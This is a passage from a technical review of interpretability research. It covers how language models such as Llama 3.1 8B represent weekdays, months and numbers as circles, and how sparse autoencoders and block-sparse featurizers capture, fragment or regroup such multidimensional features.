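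They also tried the plane that the clustering had found in layer 8 of Mistral 7B. After the swap, the substituted answer scored an average of 2.01 points above the original, compared with 2.58 points for the plane fitted to the prompts. When they applied both planes to layer 6, the fitted plane stopped working, with an average difference of 0.03, but with the plane from clustering the substituted answer still scored 2.32 points higher. This is good evidence that the clustering found something the model uses, rather than a pattern specific to the prompts.

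The swaps show that two dimensions give the model enough information to identify the day named in the prompt. Seven separate directions in the same plane would pass the same test, so the swaps do not show that the circle is a single feature. They also do not show how the model computes Wednesday from Monday.

### Addition in base 10

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B calculates the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February. It does not rotate the point around a circle, as it would if adding two days turned the point by two sevenths of a circle. Small networks trained only on modular arithmetic do calculate with circles.

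The model's mistakes already suggest this. Moving four months around a circle is no harder from November than from January, but the model answered 100% of month questions correctly when the sum was at most 12 and only 55% when the answer wrapped into a new year. For hours of the day, accuracy fell from 100% to 61%, and for weekdays from 95% to 65%.

Feucht and colleagues looked for where the model does the calculation by learning, for each layer, a subspace whose contents can be swapped between prompts with a predictable effect on the answer. At the last token, the starting month and the number of months to add were in separate subspaces just before the neurons of layer 18. Just after those neurons, a subspace for the result appeared. The model used the same layer to calculate with weekdays and hours, and to do ordinary addition. However, a search for the circle of months or weekdays at the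 last token found nothing reliable until layers 22 to 25, although the circle was visible throughout at the token that names the starting month or day.

They then swapped activations between tasks. Copying the state for "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February", and such swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three calendar and clock tasks. In the other direction, copying the state for "six months after August" into an addition prompt made the model output 14, or sometimes 114. For months, the model gave the sum in one of these two forms more than 60% of the time, and it never output a month. Sums of 9 and 21 both correspond to September, so they share a position on a circle of twelve months, but the swap produced different numbers for them. The model therefore cannot be using that circle to store the sums. Swaps from month questions that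 the model had answered incorrectly showed that it had still computed the right sum 63% of the time.

The model does use circles for the addition, but they represent numbers. It records a sum $n$ as the angle $2\pi n/T$ on several circles with different periods $T$, including 2, 5 and 10. The sum 22 is at 72 degrees on the circle with period 10, as are 2 and 12, and at 144 degrees on the one with period 5. Its position on the circle with period 2 shows only that it is even. Several of the researchers work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, whose *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) describes the mechanism as a module that manipulates circular representations of numbers.

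28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18, perform most of this computation. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in the layer reduced it only to 86%. Feucht and colleagues also changed the model's answers to calendar questions by moving the angles on the number circles, using directions learned from addition alone. But they had to make the change ten times as large as the normal signal, which suggests that the model also relies on other information.

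In Llama 3.1 8B, the circle of months seems to be the form in which the model stores the question and later the answer, while the addition in between uses number circles. Engels and colleagues' description of the calendar circles as "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks is therefore too strong for this model. The earlier swaps are still valid, because they changed the starting day in early layers, and any method of calculation would then give a different answer. The two studies' results are also consistent about the end of the process, since Engels and colleagues found a clear circle for the answer at layer 25 of Mistral 7B, after they removed the parts of the activation that the starting day and the duration explained separately.

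The contrary evidence comes from one model. Feucht and colleagues tested only forward addition and did not work out how the model converts a sum into a month. They could not establish a consistent numbering for weekdays. One experiment worked best with Monday numbered 5, and another with Saturday numbered 0. They call this "messy", although the same neurons were clearly involved.

### Where irreducibility and intuition disagree

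Latitude and longitude count as two features under the separable condition if they are independent, even though people usually think of a location as one thing. Engels and colleagues accept this result. They don't think it is necessarily correct to treat the two as one feature just because they occur together.

However, independence depends on the texts as well as on the network. Suppose a network represents four cities as the corners of a square, and the texts mention all four equally often. Latitude and longitude are then independent, so $S$ is zero. If the texts never mention one of the cities, $S$ rises to 0.25 bits, which is higher than the value for most GPT-2 clusters. The network's weights and its representation of the other three cities are the same in both cases.

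The separable condition can also split a plane along the wrong axes. Suppose a network represents height and weight along perpendicular directions, and the two are jointly normal with the same spread but correlated. Their sum and difference are then independent, so the condition divides the plane into something like overall size and build, whether or not the network uses those quantities.

Two attributes that people would consider separate can also count as one feature. Suppose a network represents how formal and how cheerful a text is, again at right angles, and both signals are stronger in long texts. Among texts of the same length, the two attributes are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. Across all texts, however, a text with an extreme value of one attribute is more likely to have an extreme value of the other, because it is more likely to be long. The cloud of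 points is round, so rotating the axes does not remove this dependence. No narrow strip covers many of the points either, so the plane counts as one irreducible feature.

The number circles in Llama 3.1 8B are a real case of the same kind. Separate groups of neurons write to the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, and these groups write at right angles to each other, which is a good reason to call the circles separate parts. But the last digit of a number determines both whether it is even and its remainder after division by 5. If all last digits are equally common, any division of the three circles into two groups leaves at least one bit of dependence between the groups. The separable condition therefore doesn't split the circles, even though the network computes them separately.

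All of these problems arise because irreducibility is a statistical property, which Engels and colleagues list as a limitation. A definition based on interventions would reflect how the network uses a subspace, but intervention-based methods tend to favour large subspaces. When Feucht and colleagues let their method select from subspaces of different sizes, the largest allowed usually worked best. For the weekday task, the largest had eight dimensions, one more than the number of days.

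### What lies between the days

In notes that Anthropic published, Chris Olah's test for a single feature was whether the space between the days has a meaning. This continuity also matters for irreducibility. If the mixture condition is read literally, any finite set of exact points in a plane meets it. For example, a line through Monday and Tuesday contains two of the seven days, so those two can be the part where $b$ is zero. A weekday feature with nothing between the days would then be reducible, however neatly the days were arranged. Engels and colleagues do not require continuity, but they note that continuity would lower the mixture index.

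Mistral 7B places some inputs between the days. Phrases about the morning and evening of each day shifted in a similar way to the "very early" and "very late" phrases described above. The clusters from its dictionary also contained points that the researchers had not constructed, such as "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

These results are consistent with either a continuous feature or a blend of separate ones. A network with one direction for each day could represent a weekend as Saturday plus Sunday, and "very late on Monday" as a strong Monday with a weak Tuesday. A more informative experiment would test whether later calculations depend on the exact position between two days. The experiment that moved the weekday point through 100 angles comes close, but it recorded only which of the seven day names scored highest, so it could not detect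 a meaning between two days.

### A monosemantic block

Dictionary methods need a working definition of a multidimensional unit even while these questions are open. One such method, the block-sparse featurizer, groups dictionary directions into small blocks and switches each block on or off as a whole. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026), the method's underlying model is the earlier subspace formula plus a small error term.

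The method computes a list of coordinates $z_g$ for each block $g$ and keeps only the $k$ blocks with the largest norms $\lVert z_g \rVert$. All the coordinates in a kept block can be non-zero.

*Structuring Sparsity* (2026), the paper that introduced the method, interprets a block's size as how strongly its concept is present and its coordinates as how the concept varies. For images, a heatmap of the size shows where the concept appears, and the three most important coordinates set the colour at each place. In the weekday plane, the size would give the concept's strength and the angle would give the day.

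This suggests defining a block as monosemantic if it is active only when one concept is present and its coordinates indicate the value of that concept in the same way on every input. Both requirements are necessary. A plane in which half of the angles stand for weekdays and the other half for colours fails the first, because a large activation could mean either a weekday or a colour, even though each angle has a consistent meaning. A block that is active only for weekdays but gives Tuesday a different angle in every context fails the second.

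The definition works only for features that meet the scaling condition. Suppose a block stores the map positions of US cities, with the centre of the country at zero. The size of the block is then the distance from the centre, so a city in Kansas would appear barely present and Seattle strongly present. The block would need an extra dimension for presence, as in the earlier example that stored longitude and intensity together.

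### Which scores carry over

Existing monosemanticity scores assume that each unit has one number per input, and the simplest way to get that number for a block is to use the size of its activation. This works for specificity and sensitivity, which are the precision and recall of a unit. Specificity also detects the trivial case where the subspace is the whole activation space. That space is active on every input, so its specificity for weekdays equals the share of inputs that contain a weekday.

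Scores based on similarity are harder to transfer. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, defined one for networks that process images. For every pair of images $n$ and $m$, a separate network measures their similarity $s_{nm}$. The score of a unit is the average similarity, weighted by how strongly both images activate the unit:

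$$MS = \frac{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m}$$

Here $a_n$ is the unit's activation on image $n$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The best original neuron in each tested layer of the image model CLIP scored 0.01, while the best entries in the largest dictionaries scored 1.00. People asked to choose which of two sets of images was more focused on a single concept agreed with the score 82.8% of the time.

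When block size is used as the activation, this score penalises a block for representing more than one value. Suppose a colour block is equally active on a red car, a green field and a blue sky, and each pair of images has a similarity of 0.2. The block scores 0.2, the same as a polysemantic neuron that responds to three unrelated things. One could instead weight each pair by the dot product of its coordinates, $z_n \cdot z_m$, with negative values set to zero. The score would then mostly compare images with similar coordinates, such as red things with red things. But this would bring back the problem of the trivial subspace. The whole space could score well, because images with similar activations across it tend to be similar.

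*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) uses two scores for language models. The simpler one lists the 80 neurons with the highest average activation for each concept and measures how many appear on every list. For parts of speech, the overlap was about 38% in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, and about 18% in a sparse autoencoder with 16,000 entries. Blocks could be scored the same way by ranking them by average size, but a block that correctly represents part of speech would appear on every list and count as polysemantic. The score is therefore useful for blocks only if the concepts are not values of the same feature.

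Their other score measures how different a neuron's activations are for $k$ concepts. Let $f_i$ be the distribution of its activation when concept $i$ is present, $M$ the average of these distributions, and $H$ the entropy, which measures in bits how spread out a distribution is:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

$D$ is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. On a dataset of encyclopedia articles in 14 categories, $D$ averaged 0.405 over all neurons in Gemma-2-2B and 0.680 over all 65,000 entries in a sparse autoencoder.

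A neuron can have a high score even if it responds to more than one concept. If its activation is always 1 for sports and always 3 for business, $D$ is 1. Fereidouni and colleagues consider such a neuron arguably monosemantic because the concept can be identified from its activation. Under the scaling condition, it is not monosemantic, since tripling its activation changes its meaning from sports to business.

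The formula can use the joint distribution of all of a block's coordinates instead of a single number, though estimating that distribution takes much more data as the number of coordinates grows. If the concepts are the seven days, $D$ then measures how well the block distinguishes them, which is the value half of the definition. But when all concepts are equally common, the numerator equals the mutual information between the concept and the activation. Adding coordinates can never reduce mutual information, so no subspace can score higher than the whole activation space.

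A score for blocks therefore has to combine a test of values with a test of presence, such as specificity. The result still depends on which concept the person writing the description chooses. A four-dimensional block that represents both weekdays and months would fail as a weekday block but could pass as a block for calendar terms. The description alone gives no reason to split the block, but irreducibility does if weekdays and months vary independently or appear in different texts.

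## How a dictionary of directions represents a curved feature

A sparse autoencoder cannot store a circle as a single dictionary entry. If a network places the weekdays on a circle, the autoencoder has to rebuild each point from a few directions. Many dictionaries can do this almost perfectly, so we cannot tell from a low reconstruction error how a dictionary divides the circle. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three possibilities: capture, shattering and dilution.

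### Three ways to cover a circle

Suppose the weekday circle floats above its plane, so that a day at angle $\theta$ has the coordinates $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta, 2)$. The third coordinate is the same for every day and indicates that a weekday is present. A dictionary could cover this circle with three directions at right angles to each other:

- $v_1 = (0.82, 0, 0.58)$
- $v_2 = (-0.41, 0.71, 0.58)$
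- $v_3 = (-0.41, -0.71, 0.58)$

For a day at angle $\theta$, the three directions have strengths $1.15 + 0.82\cos(\theta - \varphi)$, where $\varphi$ is 0°, 120° or 240°. These strengths never reach zero, so all three are active on every day. Another dictionary could have seven directions, each pointing straight at one day, and use one at a time.

| Day | Strengths of three shared directions | Strengths of seven day directions |
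|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.97, 0.75, 0.75 | 2.24 for Monday, 0 for the rest |
| Tuesday | 1.66, 1.45, 0.35 | 2.24 for Tuesday, 0 for the rest |
| Wednesday | 0.97, 1.93, 0.56 | 2.24 for Wednesday, 0 for the rest |

Both dictionaries rebuild the days exactly. The three shared directions are an example of capture, in which a small, fixed group of directions spans the subspace that contains the manifold. Formally, a sparse autoencoder captures a manifold $M$ with precision $\varepsilon$ if there is a group $S^*$ of dictionary directions, no larger than the number of dimensions $M$ spans, such that

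$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \in S^*} f_i(x)\, v_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in M$$

The group has to be the same for every point, and only the strengths $f_i(x)$ may change.

The seven directions for the days of the week are an example of shattering, in which separate directions cover separate stretches of the manifold. Moving along the curve switches one direction off and the next one on. Shattering a longer curve takes more directions, whereas the number of directions in a capturing group depends only on how many dimensions the curve spans.

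In dilution, several directions are active at each point, and the active set changes gradually along the curve. The sets overlap heavily, but no small group accounts for the whole manifold. The total number of directions is often about ten times the number of dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues call both shattering and dilution "tiling" and compare it to place cells in an animal's hippocampus, each of which fires when the animal is in one part of its surroundings.

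### When a small group is enough

Bhalla and colleagues prove a theorem about when capture happens. Let the manifold lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace, after subtracting any constant offset, and let $\mu$ be the largest absolute dot product between two different dictionary directions. The theorem assumes three things:

- Some group $S^*$ of exactly $k$ dictionary directions spans the manifold's subspace.
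- The dictionary is incoherent enough, meaning that $\mu < 1/(2k-1)$.
- The reconstruction error is at most $\lambda$ everywhere on the manifold.

An idealised decoder then captures the manifold to a precision of $C\lambda$, where $C$ depends only on $\mu$ and $k$. The limit on $\mu$ is 1/3 for a manifold that spans a plane, 1/5 for three dimensions and 1/19 for ten. When the dot products are within this limit, directions outside the group are poor substitutes for those inside it. The proof shows that the strengths of the outside directions add up to no more than a multiple of $\lambda$, so dropping them reduces precision only slightly.

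The theorem assumes that the dictionary already contains a spanning group, but training might never produce one. The directions for the seven days of the week also violate the incoherence condition by a wide margin, because neighbouring days have a dot product of 0.92.

The idealised decoder is orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks the direction that best matches the activation, removes that part, and repeats on what remains. A real encoder instead computes all its readings in one pass. Matching pursuit can also use negative strengths. With non-negative strengths, two perpendicular directions reach only a quarter of a flat circle centred on zero, which is why the example above needed a raised circle. The theorem therefore shows that capture is possible with a suitable dictionary, but it doesn't show that training will find one.

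### Shapes with a known answer

To see what training finds, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data from eight types of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six versions of each type and placed each of the 48 shapes in its own randomly oriented subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Every data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen shapes, plus a little noise. They gave all the shapes the same average size so that larger ones would not dominate training.

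They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 directions on two million of these sums. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the $k$ largest readings and sets the others to zero, with no penalty on strengths. This $k$ is a limit on the whole code, unlike the $k$ in the theorem. For each shape, they then picked the directions that best explained its contribution, taking as many directions as the shape spans dimensions, and measured how much of the contribution these directions rebuilt.

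Capture was best when the limit $k$ was about 4. With smaller limits, different shapes shared directions, and unrelated groups of directions each covered part of a shape. Larger limits caused dilution, with many redundant directions active at each point.

The exact optimum deserves some caution. Four shapes span between ten and eleven dimensions on average, so four active directions cannot fully capture all of them at once. Another measure, the pattern of which directions are active together, was cleanest when $k$ was between about 8 and 16. The benchmark is also fairly easy in one respect, because the 48 shapes span about 126 dimensions in total, just under the 128 available, so they barely have to share dimensions.

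### The same test on Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues next trained autoencoders on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, whose activation space has 4,096 dimensions, using 500 million tokens of text. The dictionaries had either 32,768 or 65,536 directions. The five architectures differ mainly in how they keep the code sparse:

- The standard design penalises the sum of the strengths.
- TopK allows a fixed number of active directions per token.
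- BatchTopK applies the same limit on average over a batch of tokens.
- JumpReLU sets readings below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged.
- Matryoshka arranges its directions in nested groups, so that smaller dictionaries sit inside larger ones.

The main analysis kept only autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations. The researchers collected activations for concepts such as temperature, age, colour, weekday and year by filling in templates like "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside". They then repeated the test they had run on the artificial data, allowing more and more directions for each manifold.

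The share of variance explained levelled off only when the number of directions was well past the number of dimensions the manifold spans. Dilution predicts this, since a captured manifold would need no more directions than the dimensions it spans. However, the published curve is an average over manifolds and architectures, so some dictionaries may still capture some manifolds.

A tuning curve shows how strongly one direction is active at each value of a concept. On the manifold of years, the curves were smooth and overlapped, as expected from tiling. But most autoencoders also had some directions that carried information about the decade and others for the last digit of the year. A last-digit direction is active once every ten years, so it does not cover a single stretch of the manifold. It may partly just identify a token, because Llama 3.1 8B splits a year such as 1987 into "198" and "7",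 and the researchers recorded activations at the last token.

For weekdays, they sampled points throughout the three-dimensional space around the manifold, ran each point through an autoencoder, and coloured it by the direction that was most active. Different days got different regions, whose shapes depended on the architecture.

### What each encoder assumes

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains these shapes in terms of each direction's receptive field, the set of activations for which the direction is active. In a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder, a direction is active when its reading exceeds a threshold, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Such a direction can pick out a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all others.

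In the flat weekday circle, a Tuesday direction with a threshold of 0.8 is active only for Tuesday as long as every day has strength 1. Tuesday then gives a reading of 1, and Monday and Wednesday give 0.62. But Wednesday at strength 2 gives a reading of 1.25, so the Tuesday direction is active for it too.

A TopK encoder compares readings with each other instead. If it keeps only the largest, Wednesday at strength 2 gives a reading of 2 on its own direction and 1.25 on Tuesday's, so the encoder keeps Wednesday's. The same happens at any strength, so TopK suits concepts that differ in angle. Its weakness is that it uses the same number of directions for every input, as if all concepts had the same dimension.

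Hindupur and colleagues tested both predictions on artificial clusters of points, each representing a concept. They scored directions by F1, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1. ReLU and JumpReLU directions scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate from the rest, but never above 0.5 on a cluster that required a curved boundary. TopK did somewhat poorly on both. In another test, five clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions, and TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when its limit on active directions exceeded the cluster's dimension. The other designs used more directions for clusters with more dimensions.

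They also designed SpaDE, an encoder that stores points instead of directions. It measures the distance from an activation to each stored point and turns the distances into strengths that sum to one. SpaDE scored 1 on both kinds of cluster, and on activations from an image model its best entries were more monosemantic than those of the other three designs tested.

However, Hindupur and colleagues studied mutually exclusive concepts, and Bhalla and colleagues show that stored points work less well when features add together. If every activation is the sum of a weekday and a colour, a stored point near the data represents a combination such as "Tuesday and red". Covering seven days and ten colours could then take 70 points, but only 17 directions. On Llama 3.1 8B, SpaDE explained only about 62% of the variance.

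### Why training might prefer fragments

The choice of encoder affects how a dictionary divides up a manifold, but it does not explain why none of the five architectures converged on capture. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) gives two reasons, one from geometry and one from the training loss.

The geometric result concerns a feature that fills a sphere of radius $t$ in a $d$-dimensional subspace. Suppose the autoencoder may use at most $k$ directions at a time for this feature, with $k < d$, and must rebuild every point to within an error $\varepsilon$. The number of directions $N$ that it needs satisfies

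$$N \ge C \left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. The proof compares areas. Any $k$ directions span a flat subspace, and the points of the sphere within $\varepsilon$ of it form a thin band whose area is at most proportional to $(\varepsilon/t)^{d-k}$. The number of possible groups is at most about $N^k$, and together their bands have to cover the sphere.

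In a plane, if only one direction can be active at a time and the allowed error is 10%, each direction covers 5.7 degrees on either side. Covering the circle takes 16 directions if strengths can be negative and 32 if they cannot. In four dimensions, with the same error and one active direction, $(t/\varepsilon)^{(d-k)/k}$ grows from 10 to 1,000. If two directions can be active together, it is 10 again. When $k = d$, $d$ perpendicular directions are enough to reconstruct every point exactly.

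Dalili and Mahdavi's other result says that the standard loss favours additional directions even when such a set of perpendicular directions is available. They write the loss as half the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the strengths. Take a point at distance 1 from zero, halfway between two perpendicular directions, and let $\lambda = 0.1$:

| Directions used | Best strengths | Half the squared error | Penalty | Loss |
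|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular ones | 0.61 and 0.61 | 0.010 | 0.121 | 0.131 |
| One pointing at the activation | 0.90 | 0.005 | 0.090 | 0.095 |

Rotating the two axes does not help, because some other point then lies halfway between them. For points spread evenly over the sphere, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding any direction between the axes lowers the average loss, provided $\lambda$ is small enough relative to $t$. Therefore, when the dictionary can hold more than $d$ directions, $d$ perpendicular directions do not minimize the average loss.

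The proof considers a single feature and assumes the best possible code for every input. In a full dictionary, a direction used for one feature is unavailable for others. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) analyses this trade-off with a model of how autoencoders allocate their capacity. The proof also depends on the penalty, which TopK lacks, and Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that it does not show that TopK training must lead to a fragmented dictionary.

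Their own experiment with TopK supports the geometric result more clearly. They summed four features at a time, from a set of 256 with 1 to 16 dimensions each, and counted how many directions accounted for 90% of each feature's reconstruction. When the encoder could use 64 directions per input, a 4-dimensional feature took about 8 and a 16-dimensional feature about 32. That is two per dimension, probably because strengths can't be negative, so each dimension needs one direction for positive values and another for negative values. With a limit of 32, the 4-dimensional features still took 8, but the 16-dimensional ones took 647, and the dictionary explained only 47% of their variance.

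So a TopK autoencoder can represent a multidimensional feature with few directions if its limit on active directions is high enough. A limit that is too low forces it to fragment the feature, but fragmentation can also occur when the limit is too high. With 256 directions and four active at a time, TopK still divided a circle, a sphere and a helix into local regions, although none of them spans more than three dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues also found dilution at high limits.

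Published dictionaries for real models are less redundant than the exponential bound might suggest. Dalili and Mahdavi grouped similar directions and compared the number of directions in each group with the number of dimensions needed to explain 80% of the group's variance. The median ratio was 2.2 for GPT-2 and 1.7 for Mistral 7B. Grouping by similarity could miss pieces of a manifold that point in very different directions, so the true redundancy may be higher.

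### Putting the pieces back together

If a dictionary has divided a manifold among many directions, a researcher can try to regroup them afterwards. The obvious approach is to group directions that point in similar ways, as Engels and colleagues did, but this can fail with both capture and tiling. The three directions that captured the raised weekday circle are at right angles to each other, so their similarity is zero. When directions tile a flat circle, the Monday and Thursday directions have a dot product of −0.90, which means they point in nearly opposite ways.

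Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which directions are active together. Simple counts are misleading, because a direction that is active on nearly every input coincides with everything, and two directions can coincide only because both are linked to a third. To separate direct links from indirect ones, the researchers use a pairwise Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. They set $s_i$ to 1 if direction $i$ is active and to −1 if it is not, and fit a probability distribution $p(s)$ of the form

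$$\ln p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} s_i\, J_{ij}\, s_j$$

The field $h_i$ accounts for direction $i$'s own tendency to be active. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the link between two directions given the state of all the others, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent given those states. With only two directions and both fields at zero, a coupling of 1 would make the directions $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely to be in the same state as in different states, and a coupling of −1 would reverse that ratio.

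The signs of the couplings help to distinguish the three ways of representing a manifold:

| Representation | Number of directions in the group | Couplings within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | About the number of dimensions spanned | Mostly positive, since the directions are active together |
| Shattering | Much larger | Mostly negative, since each direction excludes the others |
| Dilution | Much larger | Mixed |

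The method groups directions by the absolute values of their couplings, because a strong negative coupling is as informative as a strong positive one. It then checks whether each group's activity is low-dimensional, as it should be if the group represents a manifold.

To compare grouping signals, the researchers took the three most relevant directions for each of three concepts (colours, weekdays and temperature) in Llama 3.1 8B. Ising couplings separated the concepts clearly, while similarity between directions and correlation between strengths did not. However, the test covered only nine directions, and a simpler measure, the probability that one direction is active given that another is, worked about as well as the Ising model. Similarity can still be useful, since Engels and colleagues used it to find the weekday and month circles.

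Without using labels, the method recovered manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias from a whole dictionary. It also found one nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

Even so, Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of analysis "a workaround, not a solution". Some directions respond to parts of several manifolds, which blurs the couplings, and the tiling the autoencoder learned limits the quality of the groups. Dilution, which the team observed in Llama 3.1 8B, is the hardest case because its mixed couplings do not form clear groups. Goodfire, where most of the team works, later described the geometry as fragmented rather than lost, but recovering it takes additional computation. Dalili and Mahdavi avoid regrouping by using subspaces as the dictionary entries.

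### Labels and steering

Researchers usually label a direction by showing a language model the texts that activate it most strongly. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives an example from the temperature manifold. One direction, labelled "Cold weather and its effects", is active at one end, and another, labelled "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments", is active at the other. Both labels are reasonable, but neither shows that the two directions belong to a single scale, so someone reading the list of labels would find several weather-related concepts but no label for temperature itself.

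These directions could still pass the 2023 test for monosemanticity. A direction that is active only for cold weather, or only for Tuesday, has one meaning. Capture, the more compact arrangement, produces directions that are harder to label. Each of the three directions that captured the weekday circle is active on all seven days, so the best label for each is "day of the week". All three would then have the same label, and the ratios between their strengths would determine the day. Scoring directions one at a time can therefore give a higher score to a dictionary that breaks a feature into pieces.

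Fragmentation also complicates steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. Suppose someone wants to move an activation on the flat circle from Monday to Thursday by adding the Thursday direction:

| Strength added | Resulting angle | Distance from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° (Monday) | 1 |
| 1 | 77° (between Tuesday and Wednesday) | 0.45 |
| 2 | 133° (between Wednesday and Thursday) | 1.18 |
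| 3 | 143° (close to Thursday, which is at 154°) | 2.14 |

A small push toward Thursday leaves the weekday signal weak and pointing to the wrong day, while a large push gets it close to Thursday only at more than twice its normal strength. Replacing the weekday part of the activation would avoid this, but requires knowing the whole plane.

Bhalla and colleagues steered along manifolds by averaging the activations for successive ranges of a concept's values and moving in small steps from each average to the next. Moving along the temperature manifold smoothly changed the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly" and "hot". Bhalla and colleagues suggest that steering with a single direction often works poorly because it pushes activations off the manifold. This is plausible, but they did not test single-direction steering on the same prompts, so their experiment does not show how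 much of the difficulty comes from fragmentation.

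## Dictionaries whose unit is a subspace

Regrouping directions after training can recover a feature only as well as the dictionary preserved it. After finding manifolds this way in Llama 3.1 8B, Goodfire concluded that processing a finished dictionary was probably not the most efficient approach and began developing new architectures. One alternative is to make each dictionary entry a small subspace from the start, so that a single entry can represent a whole multidimensional feature. The idea comes from statistics, where Yuan and Lin published the group lasso, a method for selecting whole groups of variables, in 2006. Twenty years later, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues applied it to image models in *Structuring Sparsity*, and Dalili and Mahdavi applied it to language models.

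### Why the penalty counts blocks

Suppose that an activation is a sum of contributions from a few features, as in the additive model of Bhalla and colleagues, and that feature $g$ lies in a subspace with $b$ dimensions. Then

$$x = \sum_g V_g z_g + \text{noise}$$

The $b$ columns of $V_g$ are perpendicular unit vectors, the list $z_g$ holds the feature's coordinates, and the noise is normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$ in every dimension. To work out the most probable coordinates for a given activation, one also has to assume how probable they were beforehand. Fel and colleagues use a spike-and-slab prior, which has two parts:

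- **Spike:** with probability $1-q$, the feature is absent and all its coordinates are exactly zero.
- **Slab:** with probability $q$, the feature is present and its coordinates are equally likely to be anywhere within a distance $R$ of zero.

The most probable code has the smallest negative log probability. In that sum, the noise contributes the squared reconstruction error divided by $2\sigma^2$. Each absent feature contributes $-\ln(1-q)$, and each present one contributes $-\ln q + \ln \mathrm{vol}$, where vol is the volume of the ball of radius $R$. Switching a block on therefore adds the same amount wherever its coordinates lie in the ball. Multiplying everything by $\sigma^2$ and dropping the constants leaves

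$$\min_z\ \tfrac{1}{2}\Big\lVert x - \sum_g V_g z_g \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of active blocks}), \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2 \ln\!\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\,\mathrm{vol}\right)$$

This is block sparsity, which means the code must use few blocks but can use every coordinate of an active block without added penalty.

For example, if $q$ is 1% and $R$ is 2, the penalty $\lambda$ is $6.0\sigma^2$ for a one-dimensional block, $7.1\sigma^2$ for a two-dimensional block and $9.0\sigma^2$ for a four-dimensional block. A four-dimensional feature therefore has a much smaller penalty as one block than as four separate directions, which would have a total penalty of $23.9\sigma^2$. A one-dimensional feature has a penalty $3.0\sigma^2$ larger in a four-dimensional block than in a one-dimensional block. The exact penalties depend on the units of the activations, because the formula compares the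 probability of the spike with the density of the slab.

The choice of axes within a block is arbitrary, so rotating them should not change the penalty. Since a rotation can move a point to any other point at the same distance from zero, the penalty can depend only on that distance, which is the norm $\lVert z_g \rVert$. For example, Tuesday on the weekday circle has the coordinates (0.62, 0.78) with one pair of axes and (1, 0) with another. The absolute values add up to 1.40 with the first pair and 1 with the second, but the norm is 1 with both. Rotation also leaves unchanged the number of non-zero norms and the sum of the norms, which is the group lasso penalty, so either can serve as the penalty.

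### Three block-sparse featurizers

Finding the best set of blocks is NP-hard in general, so a practical method needs an approximation. Fel and colleagues tried three, all with the same linear decoder:

| Featurizer | How it computes the coordinates | How it selects blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | A freely learned linear map plus an offset | Keeps the $k$ blocks with the largest norms |
| Grassmannian | The decoder's own directions, times one learned scale | Keeps the $k$ blocks with the largest norms |
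| Group Lasso | A freely learned linear map plus an offset | Shrinks every block and drops the small ones |

None of them uses ReLU, because a block with only non-negative coordinates could not reach its whole subspace.

In the Grassmannian version, the directions within each block are perpendicular unit vectors. A block's norm is therefore proportional to the length of the activation's projection onto that subspace, and the featurizer keeps the subspaces with the longest projections. Gradient steps gradually make the directions less perpendicular, so the training code makes them perpendicular again every 20 steps.

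The Group Lasso version replaces $z_g$ with

$$\max\!\left(1 - \frac{\theta_g}{\lVert z_g \rVert},\ 0\right) z_g$$

where $\theta_g$ is a threshold learned for that block. Its loss also includes the sum of the norms. With a threshold of 0.5, a block at (1.2, 1.6) shrinks to (0.9, 1.2), so its norm falls from 2 to 1.5 but its angle stays at 53 degrees. A block at (0.3, 0.4) has norm 0.5 and drops out. Subtracting 0.5 from each coordinate separately would have moved the first block to (0.7, 1.1), at 58 degrees, which on a weekday circle would mean a slightly different time of the week.

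### SASA and the rank of a block

The subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA) of Dalili and Mahdavi is close to the vanilla featurizer. Its encoder computes $r$ coordinates for each of $K$ groups, and a "Top-$s$ gate" keeps the $s$ groups with the largest norms. SASA adds a way for groups of equal width to represent features of different dimensions.

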